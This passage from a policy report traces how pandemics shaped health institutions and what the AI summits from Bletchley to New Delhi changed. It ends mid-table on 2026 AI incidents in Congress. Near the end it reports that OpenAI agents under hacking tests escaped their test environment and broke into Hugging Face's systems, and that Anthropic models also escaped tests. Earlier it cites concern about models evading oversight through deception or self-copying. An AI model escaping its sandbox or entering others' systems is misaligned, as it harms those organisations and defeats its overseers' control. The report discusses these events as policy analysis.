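| Bird flu, from 2003 | US law on vaccine liability, a US agency for developing vaccines and drugs, a global system for sharing flu viruses | An American-funded programme to watch for new viruses in animals |
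| Flu pandemic, 2009 | Few new institutions | WHO's budget for outbreaks, which governments halved |
| Ebola, 2014–2016 | WHO's emergencies programme and contingency fund, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research | The White House's separate office for global health security, and a World Bank insurance scheme |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Fund, WHO's pandemic intelligence hub, amended Health Regulations | A new White House pandemic office, left nearly empty in 2025 |

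SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770. Chinese officials had concealed its spread for months, and the international rules then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had decided in 1995 to revise those rules but made slow progress until SARS. The 2005 regulations require a government to notify WHO of any possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and they let WHO use information from other sources. SARS, like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, seems to have sped up a reform that was already under discussion. The rules have lasted, but a government can accept a duty to report outbreaks without paying for the laboratories needed to detect them.

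The animal surveillance programme shows that an initiative can last for years and still lack funding when governments need it. A former participant wrote in Newsday that it began in response to bird flu and continued through the 2009 and 2014 outbreaks, but lost its funding in 2019. It might not have detected COVID-19 anyway, since scientists still disagree about how that virus reached people.

### When did Congress pay attention?

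DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of these diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* for every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, then estimated how the counts changed as human cases worldwide rose. The table shows the effect of a typical rise in cases (one standard deviation). DeLeo and colleagues read their coefficients directly as percentages, which is roughly right for small effects but badly understates large ones, so the table uses the standard formula to convert the coefficients to percentages.

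| Disease | Rise in cases | Change in *Congressional Record* entries | Change in *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 685 | +17% (weak evidence) | +37% |
| Bird flu | 8 | +37% | not detectable |
| Swine flu (2009) | not given | not detectable | not detectable |
| Ebola (2014 epidemic) | 1,526 | not detectable | +48% |
| COVID-19 | 1.7 million | about double | about 30 times as many |

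An increase of eight human bird flu cases, all outside the United States, was associated with a large rise in mentions in Congress. The 2009 pandemic reached every American state but had no detectable effect on mentions. Congress was evidently responding to more than the number of people who were ill. But the estimates relate attention to cases in the same quarter, so they cannot show how long members kept talking about a disease after cases had fallen. Bird flu cases also continued for years, so other events in that period could more easily have distorted the result.

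### Can governments act before an outbreak?

Bird flu fits a theory that Rob DeLeo set out in *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015). DeLeo argued that a problem that has not yet done much harm reaches the agenda mainly through indicators, statistics such as the number of human cases or infected flocks. Most research on events, by contrast, starts from harm that has already happened. Officials have time to write plans and pass laws before the disaster if indicators rise slowly, but a very fast rise affects politicians much as a sudden event does. DeLeo and colleagues therefore place indicators and events on a continuum.

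The United States prepared extensively for bird flu in 2005 and 2006, although it had no cases. President George W. Bush published a national strategy, and Congress voted billions of dollars for vaccines and drugs. Congress also protected manufacturers from lawsuits over emergency vaccines and created an agency, BARDA, to fund the development of such vaccines. In 2020 the liability law covered COVID-19 vaccines, and BARDA paid for much of the work on them. DeLeo found that Congress mostly funded vaccines in response to the 2009 pandemic, so the bird flu scare led to more lasting American law, even though the feared pandemic never came.

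Indicators were only one reason the Bush administration acted on pandemic flu in 2005. Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the government by showing it was unprepared, and the anthrax letters were a recent memory. Bush's adviser Fran Townsend also recalled years later that he had read John Barry's history of the 1918 flu that summer and told his staff to prepare a plan. If her account is right, a book influenced a head of government, which most landmark reports fail to do. But he read it when officials were already worried about bird flu and could quickly turn his concern into a plan.

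DeLeo's work also suggests that laws passed before a disaster tend to prepare for the danger without removing its causes. For example, a vaccine stockpile makes a flu pandemic less deadly but does nothing about crowded poultry farms.

Rising indicators don't always bring action either. Bird flu spread among American dairy cows from 2024 and had infected about 70 people in the United States by early 2025, most of them mildly. In May 2025, the US health department cancelled a contract worth several hundred million dollars for a new bird flu vaccine. Its leaders distrusted the vaccine's mRNA technology, which COVID-19 had made much more politically contentious. DeLeo and colleagues accept that indicators only create an opportunity, which politicians still decide whether to use.

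### A report that waited for the next disaster

The 2009 flu pandemic was the first emergency WHO declared under the new regulations. It was milder than many had feared, and governments had bought more vaccine than they could use, so critics accused WHO of exaggerating. WHO had asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review the response. In 2011 the committee concluded that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. Its recommendations included a $100 million contingency fund and a reserve of health workers who could go wherever an outbreak started.

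Governments created neither at the time. WHO was short of money after the financial crisis, and its budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–2013 to $228 million in 2014–2015. After the first official report of Ebola in West Africa, WHO took about five months to declare an emergency. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

In 2015, WHO's members agreed to set up a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, the amount the committee had proposed four years earlier. In Kingdon's terms, the committee had prepared a solution, and Ebola opened the policy window for adopting it. A researcher who checked two years after the committee's report, before the fund existed, would have concluded that the report had failed. In 2016, WHO's members also created an emergencies programme with its own budget and staff.

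Ebola also led to CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccines against diseases with little commercial market. It began work in 2017 and presented its plans for a new phase at a conference in June 2026, according to Global Health Security Network's *Final Conference Report 2026* (2026). It may have lasted partly because several governments and foundations funded it from the start, so no single government could end it. By contrast, the White House's office for global health security depended on whoever was president. The Obama administration created it after Ebola, and the Trump administration merged it into another office in 2018.

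### Did *A World at Risk* make any difference?

In 2018 WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of politicians and experts, to warn governments about gaps in their preparations. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had chaired the commission behind *Our Common Future*, led it with Elhadj As Sy of the Red Cross. In its first report, *A World at Risk*, published in September 2019, the Board warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It asked leaders to take seven actions, with targets for September 2020.

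The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The Board had correctly described the kind of disease, although its worst case was deadlier than COVID-19. But the warning had little visible effect. Elites who answered the World Economic Forum's survey around that time ranked infectious disease only tenth by impact. Many governments did little in the weeks after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. In its next report, the Board found that leaders had made little progress on what it had asked for.

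This is not a very fair test of reports in general, because no government could have trained staff or built factories in three months, and most had already planned their 2020 budgets. But a leader who had taken the report seriously could have closed borders, ordered masks or expanded testing in January. The governments that reacted quickly, such as Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea, had mostly learned from their own outbreaks. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, for instance, South Korea changed its law to let regulators approve new tests in an emergency.

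Taiwan and Singapore are also the best evidence that concern doesn't always fade. Their last SARS outbreaks were in 2003, but nearly 17 years later their officials still had plans and used them. Officials seem to have remembered harm at home longer than harm abroad, which fits Alexandrova's finding that European leaders pay more attention to nearby crises. Other differences, such as Taiwan's control over its sea borders, may explain part of their success, but not why they acted so early.

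### How a long crisis differs from a sudden one

COVID-19 did not at first bring much deeper reform than earlier outbreaks, even though it was so much larger. DeLeo and colleagues explain this by classifying outbreaks by how quickly cases rise and how long the event lasts. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were small and short, so American politicians hardly noticed them. Bird flu built up slowly over years, which left time to prepare. SARS spread quickly but was over within months, and DeLeo and colleagues would expect such an event to leave the agenda before officials learn much from it.

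COVID-19 spread quickly and stayed. Such a crisis gives politicians several chances in a row to change policy, but they use them mostly for relief because people are still suffering. By August 2020 Congress had passed 11 laws in response to the pandemic, including one that provided about $2 trillion. The laws paid for things like tests, sick leave and loans to small businesses, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. Congress did learn in a narrower sense when it loosened the rules for the business loans after owners complained.

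The pandemic also disrupted the legislature. Members worked from home between March and June 2020, postponed most business unrelated to the pandemic and lost the informal meetings in which they usually trade ideas. The public came to notice milestones, such as the first 100,000 deaths, more than the daily case count.

DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the pandemic receded, but it did so only in part. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped a proposal for a national commission like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. By then, masks, school closures and vaccines had divided the parties for more than two years. A long crisis may have the further disadvantage of giving opponents time to organise before anyone proposes a permanent change.

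The theory works less well outside the United States. SARS was short, yet it helped produce the most important international law on outbreaks. WHO's members were already revising the existing rules when SARS began, so an outbreak's duration may matter less than whether a proposal is ready. DeLeo and colleagues did not examine whether SARS changed policy.

### Has COVID-19 made people pay less attention to other dangers?

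A pandemic may also weaken the effect of later events. The 2026 article *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* proposes that COVID-19 exposed people to so much information, falsehood and political conflict that stories about disasters lost some of their power to attract attention. The researchers call this "narrative numbing", which differs from the psychic numbing Boyer discussed in connection with nuclear weapons.

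They tested the idea with Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and followed interest in each storm over a year. Searches were significantly lower both during and after the pandemic than before it. COVID-19 could have crowded out other news during the pandemic, but that explains the later drop less well, because the competition for attention should have eased by then.

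However, six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and storms differ greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path. Google's public search data measure a topic's share of all searches, so the figure for hurricanes can fall when people search more for other things. People may also have moved to social media or chatbots for storm news. The study does not measure concern about pandemics or the attention of politicians, so it is at most a reason to test whether elites have become harder to alarm.

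### Where the Pandemic Agreement stands

WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement sets a target of 20% of participating manufacturers' production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

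The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May WHO's members gave the negotiators another year, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before they get access. The European Union has proposed a different model. Both sides accept binding contracts and a network of laboratories, but disagree about where the data should be held and when a company's obligations should begin.

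Some of the mistrust comes from COVID-19, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. African negotiators say they will not accept a system with "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). But the dispute goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a sharing system, and it covered only flu. COVID-19 drew far more attention to the dispute but did not change what each side stood to lose.

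The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027. After the September round, however, some delegates told the campaign group Third World Network that they saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

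Even if they succeed, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, which is unlikely before 2028, more than eight years after COVID-19 appeared. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, will probably not be one of the 60. It also opposed the UN's declaration on pandemic preparedness, which the General Assembly adopted on 12 October by 153 votes to 3. Cullinan reports that a civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but said it contained few measurable commitments.

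Governments are negotiating all this while outbreaks continue. An Ebola epidemic caused by the Bundibugyo virus began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 and is growing. Mpox, a disease known for decades, became an international emergency in 2022 and again in 2024, only 15 months after WHO ended the first one. International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026) reports that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had reviewed the response to COVID-19, argued in autumn 2026 that such an emergency is a sign of failure and comes too late to be the starting point for control. For now, the regulations that followed SARS, which governments amended in 2024, remain the main international law on outbreaks.

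## What did the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi change?

The first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, led to government bodies that test AI models and a scientific report that still comes out. In Seoul, companies also promised to publish safety policies, a promise that the European Union and California have since built into their rules. The next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, were mostly about investment and access to AI. By 2026 the summit declaration no longer contained the words "safety" or "risk", and four leading companies had weakened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

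### From open letters to a summit

Alarm about AI rose quickly in the spring after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but no leading company paused. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

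The same three executives met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and argued that Britain could lead a summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Sunak announced one in June. He also put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the March letter, in charge of a government taskforce on AI. In March, the government had still called it premature to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT.

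In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit on the ethics of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019, but nothing came of it. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window for the proposal opened five years later. Elite concern came before the Bletchley summit, at least in Britain, and the summit was at first a result of that concern, so we cannot count the alarm of 2023 as one of its effects.

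### What each summit promised

| Summit | Agenda | Who signed the main text | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Test models before and after release, and produce a report on the science |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Connect the new safety institutes, while 16 companies publish safety frameworks |
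| Paris, February 2025 | Jobs, culture, innovation, AI in the public interest, and safety | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Make AI more open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and growth | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States and China | Share tools through voluntary platforms, while companies publish data on how people use AI |

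The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China's signature was a diplomatic success, since some British Conservatives had opposed inviting Chinese officials at all. But China did not join the plan to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the plan's supporters as ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China had agreed only to the principles, so the practical work was a project of the United States and its partners from the start.

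Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text in Seoul, which is in some ways more alarmed in tone than Bletchley's. It describes models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Chinese officials joined the discussions in person, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) notes, but China signed neither Seoul text. The ministers also planned to define the level at which a risk counts as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, so governments missed their own deadline.

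In Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts this with the position of Vance's predecessor, Kamala Harris, who in 2023 wanted governments to address every kind of AI risk, including threats to humanity. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. A refusal to sign can therefore reflect either more or less concern about risk.

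India's declaration collected by far the most signatures. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that participating companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly. Neither promise concerns catastrophic risk. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years.

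### The safety institutes changed their names and kept working

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first one at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own the same week. The British institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, which already had £100 million. That was far more than its American or European counterparts received; Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first year. By 2025 the British institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

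Companies were slow to let the British institute test their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that, by late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to testing before release had not allowed it. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. By the end of 2025, the British institute had tested more than 30 models.

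In Britain, this testing still depended on the companies' consent. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found a year later that it had not delivered them. They suggest that ministers feared losing American investment.

Japan, South Korea, Canada and other countries planned institutes of their own, and in late 2024 the United States launched the international network that leaders had agreed on in Seoul. The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the new task of protecting American companies from "burdensome and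 unnecessary regulation" abroad. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety institutes" in its title with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

The main institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, even though a count of bodies with "safety" in their names would show a collapse. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, accepts that the British change may have been largely branding, but points out that the institute dropped a subject it had promised to study. The American institute's survival is more surprising. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, yet kept the institute and gave it new work.

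### Did companies keep the promise they made in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the most specific result of any of the summits. Sixteen companies agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how they would manage severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, describe how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if it could not. The companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

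MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the Paris deadline, bringing the total to 20. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lets readers compare the promise with the result at the end of 2025.

| Result by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
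| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Paris deadline mattered. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the summit's opening. Similarly, seven companies published safety policies at the British government's request shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023. But the eight signatories that did not produce a proper framework suffered no penalty.

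The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere got 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry. Yet a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means much better frameworks were already possible.

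More worryingly, they found that the companies had kept a lot of freedom. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, although the Seoul text commits companies to explaining such changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

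It is even harder to tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found they had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

By mid-2026 some companies had weakened their strongest promise. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Institute may not be neutral, since it wants stricter rules and wrote the 2023 pause letter, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies'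 frameworks. The index also reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no framework two years after signing.

This is close to what Downs would have expected. The pledge required almost nothing of companies in 2024, when none thought it was about to cross its own threshold, and became harder to keep as models improved. A company that paused might also lose its market without making the world much safer if its rivals carried on, which is a serious argument for a joint commitment. But the companies knew about their competitors when they signed in Seoul, and the pledge includes no exception for cases where rivals carry on.

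Laws have made it harder for companies to abandon their Seoul promise to publish a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also requires them to publicly justify any major change to the framework, a Seoul commitment that some of them had ignored. The EU's AI Act lets companies show that they meet its rules by signing a code of practice, which also requires a framework.

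However, these fines are small for a company like OpenAI, whose annual revenue in mid-2025 was more than $10 billion, or over $1 million an hour. The California law also holds a company mainly to its own written framework, which the company can rewrite to give itself more freedom. Even so, the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which the voluntary commitment alone had not achieved.

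### A scientific report with regular deadlines

At Bletchley, governments welcomed a British plan for a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field. An interim version was published for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and a second edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. The report's main editions have been timed to the summits and still cover its original subject, while the summits have moved on to others.

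Bommasani calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence on AI available to policymakers. Ninety-six experts wrote it, and 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. But he says the report collects evidence and was not designed to bring scientists to agreement, which he wants a scientific conference to do.

There is little evidence that governments use the Report. In Seoul, leaders stated their "intention" to let such assessments guide their policies. The clearest example of use is in California, where the governor's expert group drew on the Report in 2025 for its advice on frontier AI, and the state passed its law on the subject three months later. The group had many other sources, and legislators had been working on similar bills since early 2024, so the Report may have changed the arguments more than the outcome. The American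 government supported the first edition but not the second. Nobody seems to have counted how often legislators cite the Report, although parliamentary archives would make this fairly easy.

The Report also recommends no policies, which helps explain why so many governments could support it. In Kingdon's terms, it describes the problem and leaves the solution to others. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C did much the same, but the British committee that received it was already responsible for turning science into targets. Few countries have a body that does this for AI.

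In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The Dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, including the many that Britain did not invite to Bletchley. But a body in which every country has a say may find it harder to single out the dangers that come from a few companies in two countries.

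### How "safety" and "risk" left the official texts

The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" and its variants more than 15 times and "safety" about 12 times. The Seoul leaders' declaration, about half as long, uses them four and eight times respectively. The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) uses neither word, but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its short section on "secure and trusted" AI comes closest to Bletchley's subject, saying that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

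Kraus found the same change in the G7. Its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered dangers as exotic as models that copy themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety" and deals mainly with the strain on power grids and with countries that might be left behind. NATO moved in a similar direction. AI companies pledged at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to protect elections, but the pledge expired at the end of that year without a replacement.

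Falling word counts do not prove that leaders became less worried. Each host chose a different theme, and 90 governments can usually agree on less than 28 can. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. American officials may have accepted the second text because it required so little. If so, its wording reflects what the United States would accept more than what the other 89 governments believed.

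Private conversation in New Delhi seems to have differed from the official text. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that in the corridors, delegates discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out. Brakel campaigns on the subject, so people who shared his worries may have sought him out. If he is right, the texts understate elite concern in 2026. The Bletchley text may have overstated it in 2023, when the host wanted a dramatic declaration.

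### Why did governments turn towards opportunity?

Kraus gives most weight to the change of American president. The Biden administration had promoted international rules on AI, while the Trump administration saw regulation as a threat to American companies and often treated "safety" as a code word for left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation. It also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. Leaders who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington had a good reason to leave out the word "safety", whatever they thought about the dangers of AI.

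This explains the timing in 2025 well, but Kraus shows that the turn began earlier. In late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. About 18 months earlier, France itself had suggested that the EU rules cover such models. All three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration.

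France most likely reversed its position to protect its own AI industry. The French company Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. He warned that the EU's law could "kill Mistral". France later hosted the Paris summit.

Competition with China strengthened the same argument in the United States, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit. Kraus also mentions that AI had become visibly useful and profitable. By then two years had passed since the first letter without a catastrophe, which probably made the warnings easier to set aside. Nobody can fully separate these causes, because they all had similar effects at about the same time. But the French case shows that a government could endorse a strong declaration and resist a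 strong law within weeks, without pressure from Trump.

The softer language did not stop binding rules either. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law passed in September. Both had started work on these rules while concern was high. Lawmaking usually lags behind speeches by a year or more, so the texts of 2025 may affect laws only later. The European Commission had already withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

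### Was Paris a loss of nerve or a correction?

Critics thought governments backed away from AI safety at the Paris summit. Governments dropped their plan for risk thresholds, ignored the companies that had missed the deadline for frameworks, and announced investments worth more than €100 billion. One commentator called it the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit". Just before the summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that political attention might wane, that the series might drift from its focus on advanced AI, and that future hosts might lack the AI safety expertise that had helped the first two summits.

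Defenders of Paris reply that the earlier summits were too narrow. AI was already affecting jobs, elections and electricity use, and people who lose work or face a biased algorithm cannot wait for scientists to settle whether a future model might escape control. Even at Bletchley, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and most of the other countries that have to live with the results had no seat at Bletchley. The Paris summit also left an institution, Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that launched with $400 million in initial pledges.

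There is little sign that promises on present harms became firmer as promises on future ones faded, as they should have if Paris had been mainly a correction. The British institute gave up its work on bias in the same week as the Paris summit, the New Delhi text relies on voluntary measures throughout, and Brakel listed child safety among the subjects that New Delhi's official outcome left out. People who wanted more attention to present harms got a broader agenda but hardly any new obligations.

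Participation did become much wider, which may matter later. Russia, Iran and Cuba all signed in New Delhi, along with dozens of poorer countries that had never taken part in the series. But Velasco and colleagues argue that a discussion with many subjects and participants is less likely to produce a specific promise. The series supports their view so far, because its most specific promises came from the two smaller and narrower summits.

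### What would have happened without the summits?

Much of what people credit to the summits began before them. Sunak's taskforce got its £100 million in spring 2023, before he announced a summit, although the government first meant the money largely to help Britain develop and adopt AI. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies in July 2023, and the G7's code of conduct drew heavily on them. METR proposed safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three leading companies would therefore have had frameworks without the Seoul summit.

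The summits probably made more difference to the companies that were slower to publish frameworks. Nine published one only after signing or shortly before, and several did so just as the deadline arrived. The EU's rules would have forced many of them to write something by 2025 or 2026 anyway, so Seoul may only have brought their work forward by some months. But the officials who drafted the EU code and the California law had a dozen existing frameworks to learn from, and without them the rules might have been weaker or come later.

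The wording of the Seoul commitments also spread beyond the companies that signed them. Only one Chinese company had signed in Seoul, but in December 2024 a Chinese industry association published safety commitments that closely resemble Seoul's, including promises to look for severe threats and to be open about what models can do (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese firms had still not adopted the most important practice, publishing a safety framework, by mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute found none from the three Chinese companies it graded.

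Velasco and colleagues make the stronger claim that the summits gave safety teams more influence inside AI companies and led some governments to move AI up their agendas. The group includes Bengio and consulted organisers of earlier summits, so it knows the events well but also has reason to value them. An employee who can point to a public deadline does have a better argument in a budget meeting. But the memo gives no measurements, and AI's long-term rank in the World Economic Forum's surveys has barely changed since the first summit.

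The summits contributed most to creating the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes, because governments agreed to both there and no other organisation was about to create them. They did least to get governments and companies to keep their promises. The declarations from Paris and New Delhi included no request for either to account for the promises they had made in Seoul, whereas at each Nuclear Security Summit governments reported on what they had promised at the previous one.

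## Did the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 move politicians more than the summits did?

In the United States, the incidents and warnings seem to have got far more legislators talking about AI risk than any summit did. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of one researcher's public resignation. By early December, however, Congress had passed no law in response, and the main federal result was voluntary promises from six companies. The AI summits have so far led to more new institutions, though they have had three years to do so.

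### What Congress had said before July

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an inexpensive survey, gives a rough idea of the starting point in Congress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two AI models did the analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, and GPT-4o scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China. Only about 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

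The members who took AGI seriously came almost equally from both parties. But about a third of them worried only or mainly that the United States would lose a race with China, which is a reason to develop AI faster.

The scores are noisy, as the author acknowledges. Spot checks found few errors in the quotations, but the search could easily miss members who had spoken. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson as saying in 2025 that a hearing on AI had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, yet he is not on the survey's list.

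By mid-2026 AI safety advocates had counted 39 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop). This does not mean that concern had doubled, because a member could enter the count by raising the subject once, while the survey's assessments were based on everything found on each member. The count also rarely falls, since members leave it only when they leave Congress. Still, it was only a handful in early 2023, so interest was growing well before the summer of 2026. That spring Eli Crane, a Republican, asked experts at a private briefing whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

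### From the breach to the caucus

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities when they escaped the test environment. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Anthropic later said that its models had also escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems.

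On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

| Date in 2026 | Event or response | Type | Position in early December |
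|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the breach | Incident | A Senate subcommittee opened an investigation in September |
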